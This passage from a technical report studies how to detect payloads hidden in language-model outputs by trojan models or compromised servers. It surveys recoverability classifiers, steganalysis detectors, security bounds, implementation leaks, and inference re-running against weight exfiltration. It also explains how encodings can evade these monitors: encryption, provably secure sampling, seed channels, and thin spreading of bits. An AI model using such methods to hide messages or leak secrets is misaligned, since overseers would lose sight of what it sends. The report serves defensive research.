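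The difference matters when several outputs carry the same secret. If every bit is 60% reliable and errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 outputs gets about 98% of bits right. A vote over 201 outputs gets 99.8% right, enough to recover all 32 bits about 94% of the time. The outsider with the table can ignore the guesses, and so needs only about 15 outputs to reach 98%. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes the same effect for eavesdroppers trying to identify websites from encrypted traffic, whose error rate falls exponentially with the number of sessions they observe.

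The number of outputs an outsider needs for a vote grows with the inverse square of how far accuracy exceeds chance. Getting 98% of bits right would take about 420 outputs at 55% accuracy and about 10,500 at 51%. Whether a score of 55% counts as close to 50% therefore depends on how many outputs the company will publish that were written with the same password in the prompt.

Voting helps only if the errors differ between outputs. If the outsider has put "Sure" in the wrong bucket and every reply begins with "Sure", the first bit will be wrong however many replies there are. At temperature 0, the same prompt would normally produce the same text 101 times, with the same errors. A tester should vary the prompts while keeping the secret fixed, and measure the accuracy of the vote directly.

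Fano's inequality can also be used to calculate the minimum number of outputs an outsider would need to recover a secret. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) uses it this way for attacks on cryptographic keys. If each output revealed 0.93 bits of an 18.8-bit secret (0.029 bits from each of 32 tokens), an outsider would need at least 18 outputs to identify the secret nine times out of ten. The calculation requires a maximum for the information in each output, but classifiers supply only a minimum, so their results cannot show that 17 outputs are safe.

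### Encrypted payloads

A sender can encrypt the secret before hiding it. Modern encryption makes the payload look random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the key, and it can turn the same secret into different bits each time. If the cipher is sound, no efficient classifier can predict the secret better than by guessing, even with more outputs or majority votes. The receiver, who has the key, can still decrypt the payload and read the secret.

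If a model encrypts a secret before hiding it, the two recoverability scores can differ as widely as possible. Suppose the buckets are odd and even token numbers, and a tester labels the outputs with the encrypted bits. Bucket recoverability is 100%, but secret recoverability is no better than chance. A defender who knows only the secrets cannot create those labels, so they would see the same flat curve as for a clean model.

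A sender who controls the sampling can easily encrypt the secret with ordinary software before hiding it. A trojan model would have to encrypt the secret using its own weights, which is presumably much harder. Neither Meier and colleagues nor Westphal and colleagues trained a model to use a real cipher.

Mutual information does not reflect the difference between the two readers, because with unlimited computing power an outsider could break most ciphers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed predictive V-information, which measures information relative to the reader's abilities:

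$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(O \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid O)$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 q$ that any of them can achieve without the text, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid O)$ is the lowest they can achieve with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, V-information equals mutual information. For an encrypted four-letter secret, V-information is about zero for an outsider limited to efficient methods and 18.8 bits for a receiver who can decrypt the payload without errors.

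Processing a text can increase its V-information, but it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example, and the odd-even encoding is a simpler one. A linear classifier can learn almost nothing from raw token numbers, because odd and even numbers alternate. If someone first divides each number by two and keeps the remainder, the same classifier gets every bit right.

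Anwar and colleagues generalized V-information to other measures of success, including accuracy. In their version, a recoverability score minus its baseline is the information usable by the classifiers the tester allowed, so a score at chance has no meaning until the tester names those classifiers. Allowing more complex classifiers requires more data to avoid overfitting. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many outputs.

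### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to check whether a classifier has found structure or memorized examples. They trained classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same classifiers to predict those labels. A classifier can learn random labels only by memorizing the label for each word. The classifier's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

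| Classifier | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network's 97.3% is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar, since the network did almost as well on labels unrelated to grammar. Pimentel and colleagues object to this reasoning because they see no real difference between learning a task and finding the information for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that ranked last on selectivity, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective.

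For recoverability, Pimentel and colleagues have the stronger argument. There is no reason to subtract what a classifier memorizes, because an outsider who has memorized the buckets can read the payload as well as one who has discovered the rule. But control tasks are still useful here, because fixed buckets are very similar to Hewitt and Liang's random labels. A defender can take ordinary text, assign every token to a random bucket, and train the recoverability classifiers on it. If the classifiers learn these invented buckets well but score at chance on the suspect model's outputs, the low score is good evidence that the model isn't using fixed buckets. If they fail on both, the test was too weak to find anything.

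A second control guards against falsely high scores. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on a model's activations at successive steps of its reasoning, where the position of a step helps to predict the answer. Its control shuffles the labels among cases at the same position, so a probe can use only position to predict them. When the payload is ASCII text, a bit's position also helps to predict its value, and shuffling the secrets among the outputs provides the same control.

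### What a report of recoverability should state

Anyone who publishes a low score should give readers enough to judge how hard the tester looked:

- the families of classifier, with their scores on invented random buckets;
- the features, including any reduction in size and whether the classifier took one token or a whole output at a time;
- the number of labeled outputs, and how many different secrets and prompts they covered;
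- the learning curve, next to the accuracy of a lookup table;
- the source of the labels (the true payload bits or a guessed letter code), because a wrong guess can push the score toward chance;
- a 95% interval for each score.

The confidence interval should treat whole outputs as the unit, since errors cluster within them. With 200 test outputs of 32 bits each, a score of 60% has a margin of about 1.2 percentage points if all 6,400 bits are independent, but 6.8 points if the bits in each output are all right or all wrong together. Repeating the test with three random splits does not remove this uncertainty, because the splits reuse the same outputs. The tester should also choose the best classifier on separate data, since the highest of four test scores tends to overstate that classifier's accuracy.

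A classifier that recovers none of 200 whole test secrets could still have a true recovery rate as high as 1.5%, nearly 7,000 times the rate of random guessing.

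## Training a classifier to tell payload-carrying text from clean text

A recoverability test can fail to read a payload even when the text looks strange. Encrypted bits look random to an outsider, but the tokens that carry them may still be unusual choices for the model that wrote them. Steganalysis looks only for such signs. Yan and colleagues define it as classifying text as clean or payload-carrying. The training labels indicate only whether a text carries a payload, so the tester doesn't need to know the secrets or guess the letter code. But the tester needs examples of payload-carrying text, and usually has to produce them with a known encoding that may differ from the attacker's.

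### Building matched pairs

If the sender steers the sampling of an ordinary model, the tester can easily make matched examples by running the same model on the same prompts twice, first with normal sampling and then with the encoding switched on. *Generative Text Steganography with Large Language Model* (2024) describes such a test, with 10,000 clean and 10,000 payload-carrying sentences from the same model for training and another 1,000 of each for the final test. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, also keep each clean response and its word-level encodings to the same number of tokens, and test on topics absent from training.

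A defender cannot turn off a trojan model's encoding to collect clean text from it. Text from its base model is an imperfect substitute, because harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, and a classifier could learn those changes instead of the signs of a payload. A copy of the base model fine-tuned on similar texts without a payload would provide a better clean class, but the defender would have to make this copy and guess what the attacker's training data looked like.

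### Why human text is the wrong clean class

Most published detectors had an easier task. According to Yan and colleagues, the usual procedure uses human-written sentences as the clean class, then has a language model continue the openings of those sentences while hiding a payload. A classifier trained this way can score well just by recognizing machine-written text. Of the 60 detection methods in their survey, 46 used tweets, 43 used IMDB film reviews and 31 used news articles.

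Two experiments with similar detectors show how much the choice of clean text matters. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama to separate human film reviews from imitations by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The imitations carried payloads through arithmetic coding, which uses the payload bits in place of the random numbers that normally decide the next token. The detector was right 89.4% of the time. Huang, Just and colleagues (2024), in *OD-Stega*, fine-tuned a newer Llama in the same way and also tested it on arithmetic coding, but their clean text came from the same model as the payload-carrying text. Their detector was right 49.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They also used a different generator from Bai and Yang's and far fewer training texts, so the choice of clean text may not explain the whole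 difference in accuracy.

Bai and colleagues also tested a more general version of their detector on Discop, an encoding that doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities. If the encoding works as designed, its outputs have the same distribution as the model's ordinary outputs, and no test of the text can separate them. Yet the detector caught 76% of the Discop texts and flagged only 5.3% of the human reviews, for an accuracy of 85.4%. It must have been recognizing GPT-2's writing, not the hidden messages. If so, it would also flag about 76% of GPT-2's clean outputs.

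A company that screens its own model's outputs screens only machine-written text, so this would be its real false-positive rate. Accuracies measured against human text, including most of those below, can still show which detectors are more sensitive, but they give little indication of how often a detector would find a payload in a model's output.

### What each kind of detector picks up

The simplest detectors compute each token's *likelihood* under a language model and look for tokens that are less probable than they should be. The "an" in "an harbor", from the trojan model's answer about boat slips, is an extreme example.

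Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, explain why such tokens appear. In their encoding, the hidden text determines each new token's rank among the model's choices. In one magazine article, only about 40% of tokens were the model's first choice. But after "Gaius Julius", Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, so an encoding that uses the first choice only 40% of the time will often put a less likely token there. The payload-carrying texts were therefore less probable, on average, than the texts they hid. However, their probabilities all fell within the range of 1,000 real Reddit posts, so a defender who had never seen the hidden text could not have spotted them by total probability alone.

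A payload can also make text too probable. In the film reviews that Bai and colleagues used, human text had an average perplexity of 254, and text generated with arithmetic coding averaged 261. Text generated with Huffman coding, an older method that chooses only from a short list of likely tokens, averaged 119. A likelihood test should therefore have both an upper and a lower limit. It would still miss some payloads, since Westphal and colleagues prove that a large payload can leave perplexity within the normal range for fine-tuned models.

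*Neural classifiers* learn from the examples which features to look for. Convolutional networks respond to unusual short phrases, while recurrent networks process words in order and can detect unlikely sequences. Graph networks represent words as points with links between related ones, which helps them detect distant words that don't belong together. Many detectors since 2021 start from BERT, a 2018 Google model that already represents the meaning of words in context. But the five detectors that researchers most often use to test new encodings date from 2019 or 2020, so a claim that an encoding escapes detection may mean only that it escapes a small network from that time.

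Fine-tuned language models are the strongest detectors in the published comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained Llama to answer whether a given text was steganographic, adjusting about 4 million added parameters and leaving the original 6.7 billion unchanged. Yan and colleagues count only five detection methods that can use large language models and describe the approach as underexplored.

*A language model can also classify text* without any training. When ChatGPT was shown 32 labeled examples, it did worse than most of the small neural networks. The table gives accuracies from Bai and colleagues for arithmetic coding, with human text as the clean class.

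| Detector | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward network | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| Recurrent network | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional network | 68.2% | 66.0% |
| ChatGPT with 32 examples | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama 7B without fine-tuning | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| Llama 7B with fine-tuning | 89.4% | 79.3% |

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether texts seemed to be written by a person. It said yes less often as the payload grew, but this is the wrong question for a defender whose clean texts all come from a model, since a person wrote none of those either. GPT-4 is also several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's success at reading messages hidden in drawings suggests that current models would be much better at spotting crude encodings.

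### Bits per word, text length and the number of texts

The four-token model from the start of this report shows how detection depends on the amount of payload and text. The share of "cat" and "dog" falls from 75% to 50% if every token carries a random payload bit, and to 68.75% if one token in four does. Suppose the defender knows these percentages and that tokens are independent. The best possible test then just counts how often "cat" and "dog" appear. With equal numbers of clean and payload-carrying texts, its accuracy is:

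| Tokens in the text | Every token carries a bit | One token in four carries a bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 59% |
| 25 | 91% | 63% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 76% |
| 400 | Nearly 100% | 92% |

If a sender hides a quarter as many bits per token, the defender needs about 16 times as much text to reach the same accuracy (400 tokens instead of 25). Those 400 tokens carry four times as many hidden bits in total as the 25 did, so the sender benefits from spreading a message thinly over a long text.

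The number of bits per token matters only because this encoding distorts the word frequencies. The arithmetic coding that scored 49.8% in Huang and colleagues' test hid about 4 bits per token in their sample texts, four times as many as the toy encoding, and caused no distortion the detector could find. They then let the sender distort the probabilities to fit in more bits. A parameter $C$ limits the KL divergence at each token to a fraction of the entropy there. A text could hold about 20% more bits at $C = 0.01$ and up to 55% more at $C = 0.05$.

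Three detectors were trained on a mixture of these settings and tested on texts of 25 tokens. Below $C = 0.01$, all three missed more than half of the payload-carrying texts when the sender used the KL limit. Above $C = 0.05$, a fine-tuned Llama and SESY, which combines BERT with a graph network, passed 70% accuracy. A small feed-forward network struggled to reach 70% even at $C = 0.1$, and it also flagged more clean texts than the others. Readers would notice something wrong with some of the heavily distorted texts, such as a weather forecast that began "4 minutes earlier each night" and went on to "Med Decision Don".

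When Huang and colleagues retrained the detectors on texts of 100 tokens, accuracy rose at every level of distortion. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with length in their tests against human text. It was under 80% for sentences shorter than 10 tokens and at least 90% above 20 tokens, and their detectors made no mistakes above 70 tokens. Very short texts contain very little evidence for a detector to use. One detector flagged a real tweet that said only "Yay" and missed the payload in "Bit worried my poor pup".

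Pooling several texts from the same source has much the same effect as reading one long text. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time on single texts, and its scores for payload-carrying and clean texts follow bell curves of equal width. If the scores are independent, averaging them over 10 texts raises accuracy to about 79%, and over 100 texts to more than 99%, but averaging does not help a detector whose accuracy is exactly 50%.

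Pooling also magnifies systematic mistakes. If a detector has learned to recognize machine writing, pooling more texts will make it more likely to flag a clean model as hiding messages. The tester should therefore also pool outputs from several clean models and check that their averages stay below the threshold.

### New encodings, generators and subjects

A defender rarely knows which encoding an attacker will use, so a detector has to work on text unlike its training examples. Xue and colleagues tried to learn features that stay the same across different kinds of text (2024, cited in Dimgba and Williams). Yan and colleagues list further attempts from 2025 to build a universal detector.

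Bai and colleagues trained their general detector on film reviews with arithmetic coding and tweets with Huffman coding, then tried it on other combinations. These are the results for arithmetic coding:

| Test text | Subject seen in training? | Human texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yes | 5.3% | 94.1% |
| A second set of film reviews | Yes, from the first set | 3.3% | 94.4% |
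| News | No | 12.4% | 81.0% |
| Tweets | Yes, with Huffman coding only | 21.7% | 77.7% |
| Commonsense sentences | No | 22.5% | 74.3% |

The same detector's false-positive rate varied almost sevenfold between subjects. A company that sets its alarm threshold on film reviews could get four times as many false alarms on tweets. The company needs to set the threshold using clean text of the kind it publishes.

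Changing the encoding reduced accuracy less. On film reviews, where the detector had seen only arithmetic coding, accuracy was 89.3% for Huffman coding and 92.3% for adaptive dynamic grouping. The detector may have learned to recognize payloads across encodings, or it may only have learned to recognize GPT-2, which wrote all the payload-carrying texts. A tester would have to repeat the experiment with clean GPT-2 text to find out which.

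Likelihood features may transfer better to a new model. Norelli and Bronstein generated their payload-carrying texts with Llama 3 8B and scored them with Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model. Phi-3 also assigned them lower probabilities than the originals. A defender can therefore get some evidence of a payload without the model that generated the text, but the difference was an average over many texts and did not appear in some individual ones.

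A detector trained on steered sampling may also miss trojan outputs, because it learns the distortions of particular sampling rules. A trojan model may leave quite different marks, such as the odd capital letters that revealed the TrojanStego outputs. The defender should add trojan outputs to the training examples before relying on a detector to find them.

### Cheap checks for characters and tokens

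Yan and colleagues describe methods that hide a payload in a text's characters rather than its words, by inserting characters with no visible width or swapping a letter for one that looks identical but has a different code. For example, the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts. A short program can find such characters without any training by listing every character outside the expected alphabet and punctuation.

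The hits need checking because some invisible characters have ordinary uses. Zero-width joiners hold some emoji together, and Persian and Hindi text uses similar characters to control the shapes of letters. If the output is supposed to be plain English, the defender can remove all the invisible characters. Standard Unicode normalization is not enough, since it leaves zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters in place.

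Another check uses the mismatches that can appear when software converts a text back into tokens. For example, if a model writes "mountain" as "mount" followed by "ain", the software will normally produce a single token instead. Huang and colleagues reported fewer than 1 such error per 5,000 payload bits with Llama 2, and the sender had to redo fewer than 10 of 100 25-token texts.

A defender who runs the model can save the token IDs of each output, convert the output to text and back, and count the mismatches. The defender can then compare this count with the count for clean outputs from a comparable model, since those contain some mismatches too. An encoding that forces the model to choose unlikely tokens will probably cause more mismatches, because models learn mainly from text tokenized in the standard way.

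Too few mismatches can also be suspicious. Yan and Murawaki's 2025 method checks every step so that the receiver always gets the original tokens, though Yan and colleagues note that it changes the model's token probabilities. Ordinary sampling does not prevent mismatches. If 2% of clean outputs had at least one, a set of 300 clean outputs would have none only about once in 430 tries. Someone with only the published text can't run this check, because the original token numbers are gone.

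Checks on characters or tokens cannot detect an encoding that uses ordinary characters and samples from the model's own probabilities. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers scored about 50% on one such encoding in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026).

### Faults that inflate reported accuracy

Besides the use of human text as the clean class, a reader of detector papers should look for these faults:

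- *Shared topics or texts.* If outputs from the same prompt appear in both training and test data, the classifier can memorize the subject. All outputs from a prompt should stay on one side of the split. Bai and colleagues describe sets of 10,000 sentences and train their general detector on 10,000 film sentences of each class, so their film test may have reused training sentences.
- *Unmatched lengths or endings.* The human tweets in the same study averaged 10.7 tokens, and the tweets with Huffman coding 9.4. Many encoders also stop as soon as the payload is complete, often in the middle of a sentence. A classifier could then score well by checking for a final period.
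- *Only one encoding.* A high score may depend on a quirk of a single program. The tester should report each encoding separately and keep at least one out of training.
- *Equal numbers of clean and payload-carrying texts.* On news articles, the general detector caught 74.4% of texts with arithmetic coding and flagged 12.4% of human ones, which gives the 81% accuracy in the table. If only one text in 1,000 carried a payload, about one alarm in 170 would be correct.

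## What text tests cannot detect

A classifier can find a payload only if the encoding changes how often some texts appear. Researchers have designed several encodings that avoid any such change, and no amount of training will help a text classifier detect them. Trojan models do change the text, but so does harmless fine-tuning, and a defender cannot tell from the size of the change which of the two caused it.

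### A limit on every detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations for a text. Either it came from the distribution of clean texts, $P_C$, or it came from the distribution of payload-carrying texts, $P_S$. Cachin calls an encoding $\varepsilon$-secure if the KL divergence between the two is at most $\varepsilon$:

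$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)} \le \varepsilon$$

The sum runs over all possible texts $x$. The warden may know both distributions and every detail of the encoding except the key.

This definition limits how well any detector can do. A detector sorts all possible texts into two piles, flagged and not flagged. Let $\alpha$ be its false-positive rate and $\beta$ its miss rate, the share of payload-carrying texts that it fails to flag. A clean text lands in the flagged pile with probability $\alpha$, and a payload-carrying text with probability $1-\beta$. The divergence between these two-pile distributions is

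$$d(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}$$

Sorting texts into piles throws information away, so it cannot increase the divergence. Therefore $d(\alpha,\beta) \le \varepsilon$. For a detector that never flags a clean text, $\alpha = 0$ and the bound becomes $\log_2(1/\beta) \le \varepsilon$, or

$$\beta \ge 2^{-\varepsilon}$$

If the divergence over a whole text is 0.1 bits, a detector with no false positives misses at least 93% of payload-carrying texts. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate can catch at most 17% of them.

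At a divergence of zero, the bound implies $1-\beta = \alpha$, so the detector flags payload-carrying texts at the same rate as ordinary model texts. As Huang and colleagues tightened the limit on divergence toward zero, their classifiers' detection rate fell toward the false-positive rate.

With enough text, the best detector can eventually detect any divergence above zero. If a sender produces $n$ independent texts, the divergences add up, and the detector's miss rate falls exponentially with $n$. In the four-token toy model, where "cat" and "dog" became less common, the divergence in Cachin's direction is 0.19 bits per token, so in the long run the miss rate halves with about every five extra tokens.

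Cachin also warns that the definition's value depends on how accurately it describes clean messages. A string of random bits is perfectly secure if clean messages are also random bits, "but no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Similarly, an encoding with zero divergence from GPT-2 is undetectable only where people expect text from GPT-2, which is why the Discop texts stood out among human film reviews.

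### A warden with limited computing power

Cachin's warden can carry out any calculation, however long it takes. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define security against a warden with realistic computing power, using a game. The warden first draws as many clean samples from the channel as it likes. It then gets access to a machine that is either the encoder with a random key or an imitation that ignores its input and returns clean text of the same length. The warden may choose the messages for the machine to hide, and finally has to decide which machine it is. Its *advantage* is

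$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{says "encoder"} \mid \text{encoder}] - \Pr[\text{says "encoder"} \mid \text{imitation}]\bigr|$$

A warden with an advantage of 0.02 is right at most 51% of the time when the two machines are equally likely. An encoding is secure if every efficient warden's advantage shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the key length as the key gets longer.

Hopper and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, messages can be hidden so that no efficient test can detect them. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. In their construction, the sender draws ordinary samples from the channel and uses a keyed function to choose among them. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key, so the chosen samples look like any others. An efficient test that could distinguish the chosen samples from ordinary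 ones would also break the keyed function.

The proof assumes that the sender can draw perfect samples, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of their constructions. A person cannot write ten independent versions of the next sentence, because each version influences the ones after it. But software can return a language model to any point in a text and sample again, so the assumption fits language models much better than the human writers and video cameras Hopper and colleagues had in mind.

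They also require every continuation to have a probability below one half. After "Gaius Julius", Llama gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%, so the next token alone would not qualify, and the sender would have to treat several tokens as one block.

### How classifiers did against such encodings

Yan and Murawaki tested an encoding of this kind in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*. They generated 5,000 pairs of clean and payload-carrying texts with each of three models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. Both texts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so length could not help the classifiers. They fine-tuned one BERT and two RoBERTa classifiers on the texts from each model. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 52.6% across the nine classifiers. Three human judges, who saw 250 texts of each kind, did no better. Their accuracy was 47.8% for GPT-2, 46.6%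 for OPT and 50.6% for Llama.

These scores are weaker evidence that the encoding is undetectable than they appear. Each classifier trained for 20 passes over a few thousand texts in batches of 2,048, or at most about 60 updates. A classifier with so little training might also have scored 50% on a detectable encoding. The only other encoding in the comparison was SparSamp, which also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the comparison didn't test whether the classifiers could learn to spot a detectable encoding. The claim that this encoding is undetectable therefore depends on the mathematics.

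The paper also lists the divergence of several older encodings, measured on GPT-2. Cachin's bound turns these figures into a minimum miss rate for a detector with no false positives:

| Encoding | Divergence per token | Minimum missed, 100 tokens | Minimum missed, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.042 bits | 5% | Almost 0% |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.0020 bits | 87% | Almost 0% |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping | 0.00016 bits | 99% | 33% |
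| Range coding with rotation | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The 87% figure helps explain why Huang and colleagues' classifier scored no better than chance on arithmetic coding in texts of only 25 tokens. When the minimum is near zero, the bound no longer guarantees the sender any protection, though a real detector could still miss some messages. Yan and colleagues list six encodings as provably secure, but two of them, Meteor and adaptive dynamic grouping, change the model's probabilities, so a defender can learn little from the label alone.

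*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents with ordinary tools such as code execution and web search can already build such an encoding, so doing so no longer takes a specialist.

### Where implementations leak

A proof covers an idealized encoding, and the software that implements it may behave differently, for example because of finite precision. The simplest form of range coding treats a 16-bit payload as a whole number from 0 to 65,535 and gives each token an interval of that range in proportion to its probability. A token with probability 0.65 gets the interval from 0 to 42,598.4, which contains 42,599 whole numbers. The encoder therefore picks it with probability 0.650009, an error too small to notice.

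The error grows as the text goes on because each token narrows the range. Once only 64 whole numbers remain, at most 64 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens can come next. A token with a probability far below 1/64 usually gets none of these numbers, so it cannot appear.

A defender with the same model could look for this by counting rare tokens. If such tokens make up 1% of clean text, a 300-token passage has only about a 5% chance of containing none. However, most software already removes the least likely tokens before sampling, so the defender has to know the sampling settings to know how many to expect. Yan and Murawaki's rotation step shifts the number by a random fraction before each token, which fixes the fault because every token then keeps its exact probability.

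The stopping point can reveal a payload even when every token has the right probability. Yan and Murawaki's encoder ends the text as soon as the tokens identify the payload. For a 128-bit payload, this happens when the combined probability of the tokens has fallen to about $2^{-128}$, so the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over the text reaches 128 at about the last token. A text without a payload would end near that total only by chance.

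A defender who has the model and the prompt can easily add up $-\log_2 p$ over a text's tokens and check whether the total ends near the payload size. The security proof sets the stopping point aside on the assumption that an outsider cannot compute it efficiently. On GPT-2, a 128-bit payload takes about 22 tokens. If $-\log_2 p$ varies by around 4 bits from token to token, perhaps one clean text in eight would end as close to 128 bits by chance as a text carrying a payload, and five in a row would do so about once in 33,000 tries. BERT and RoBERTa did not have GPT-2's probabilities, so their scores are weak evidence of how well this check performs. The check works only on texts that end where the payload ends.

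Repeated text is another possible clue. The encoder always produces the same text from the same key, prompt and payload, whereas ordinary sampling would almost never repeat 22 tokens at this level of entropy. A defender who can send the same prompt twice can therefore check for identical replies, but would have to rule out a fixed seed or a temperature of 0, which also produce them.

Senders also have to handle mismatches that appear when software converts text back into tokens. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies. Three leave the model's probabilities unchanged, and of those, only SyncPool guarantees that the receiver reads the payload correctly. A sender who uses any of the other five must accept either some reading errors or some distortion that a defender might detect.

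All these clues come from particular programs, and a careful sender can avoid them, so a defender who finds none has learned little about whether the text contains a hidden message.

### Re-running the model

A defender who controls the servers can use information missing from the text. Software makes its random choices with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed series of random-looking numbers. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should produce almost exactly the same text every time. An encoding may match the model's probabilities perfectly across all seeds and still produce the wrong text for the seed the server was supposed to use. Cachin's framework allows for this because the warden may have outside information that affects what a clean message looks like.

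Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this idea against an attacker who has taken over a company's server and tries to steal the model by hiding its weights, piece by piece, in ordinary replies to users. A separate trusted server receives each prompt, reply and seed, and recomputes the probabilities at every position. It can process the whole reply in a single parallel pass, which typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generating the reply one token at a time.

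The trusted server then uses the seed to work out which token should have come next. One common sampling method lays the tokens end to end between 0 and 1. In the toy model, "cat" takes up 0 to 0.5, "dog" 0.5 to 0.75, "run" 0.75 to 0.875 and "jump" the rest. If the seed gives 0.62, the next token should be "dog", so a reply with "jump" in that place is suspicious. But if the seed gives 0.7499 and the reply has "run", the likely cause is a rounding difference between two processors, because honest runs of a large model rarely agree to the last decimal. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token is under normal rounding noise and flag the very unlikely ones as suspicious.

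The check limits leaks because an attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only tokens that pass it. If $m$ tokens would pass at some position, the choice among them carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits, which is zero when only one token passes. For example, if two tokens pass at one position in 100 and only one passes everywhere else, the attacker can hide at most 0.01 bits per token on average. The attacker might also use a few tokens that fail the check, since these could be mistaken for normal false alarms, so a full bound must account for the false-positive rate. Rinberg and colleagues prove three bounds under different assumptions about the attacker.

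The paper tests the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could leak to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, which is below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions. A million checks of honest output would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

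Limiting leakage to 0.5% of the output helps protect a terabyte of weights but not a password. A random four-letter password contains about 18.8 bits, which is also 0.5% of a 470-character reply at 8 bits per character. An attacker may not manage to leak that much, but the limit does not rule out leaking the whole password in one short reply.

Some checks that need less computation compare a fingerprint of the model's internal activations with one from a trusted copy, but they would miss a sender who steers the sampling. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest server could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and submit a matching fingerprint. Cryptographic proofs that the server ran the model correctly would be stronger, but for models the size of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

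Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a channel in which the random seed carries the message, while the weights, the sampling software and the distribution of outputs stay the same. If the server chooses its own seeds, a re-run with the same seed will reproduce the text and so fail to detect the channel. The defender has to choose the seeds, or at least make sure that the server cannot.

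Re-running also fails to detect a trojan model, whatever the seed. The encoding is in the weights, so an honest server running those weights will produce output that contains the secret, and the trusted server will produce the same tokens when it repeats the calculation. For this reason, Rinberg and colleagues exclude leaks that are the model's intended behavior. Using the base model for the re-run would not help, because any fine-tuned model, harmless or not, would fail the check.

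### The drift that fine-tuning causes

A defender with the base model can still measure how much the suspect model differs from it, but harmless fine-tuning also changes a model. In the experiments by Westphal and colleagues, one heavily trained version of Ministral wrote noticeably worse text, but the other trojan models stayed about as coherent as their base models. The KL divergence and perplexity of these other models rose more clearly, but stayed within the range the researchers consider typical of heavy fine-tuning.

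The typical range is taken from earlier work, so the comparison does not include harmless fine-tunes of the same models. The KL divergence measurement may also hide differences. As described, each model writes its own 32-token reply, and the two models' probabilities are compared position by position. After the first token that differs, the models are continuing different texts, so their probabilities would diverge widely after any fine-tuning, with or without a payload. Running both models over the same text would be a more sensitive test.

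The effect was plainer on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where the trojan models trained on TrojanStego-style data scored 9 to 33 percentage points below their base models. But lower scores are also an unreliable sign. When Westphal and colleagues added ordinary instruction data to the training, one Llama model's average drop in score shrank from 9.1 points to 2.7, while its exact-match rate rose from 30% to 38%.

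### Two lower bounds

Westphal and colleagues' trojan models hid one bit per token, but they claim that a model could hide much more without differing from its base model more than a harmlessly fine-tuned model would. They support this with two proofs about the smallest change that an encoding requires.

Both proofs divide the vocabulary into $n$ buckets, so each token carries $\log_2 n$ bits. They assume that every bucket is equally likely to be the required one and that software always picks the most probable token. The trojan model must therefore make a token from the required bucket its most probable. The token that requires the least change from the base model is $t^\star$, the bucket's most probable token under that model.

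The bound on KL divergence, with $P$ for the base model's probabilities and $Q$ for the trojan model's, is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(Q\,\|\,P)\bigr] \ge \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{Z}\right]$$

The cheapest way to bring $t^\star$ to the top is to raise it and lower the tokens above it until they are level. Their common value $r$ is the geometric mean of their original probabilities. All other tokens keep their probabilities for the moment. The new total is

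$$Z = (k+1)\,r + \sum_{\text{other tokens}} p_t$$

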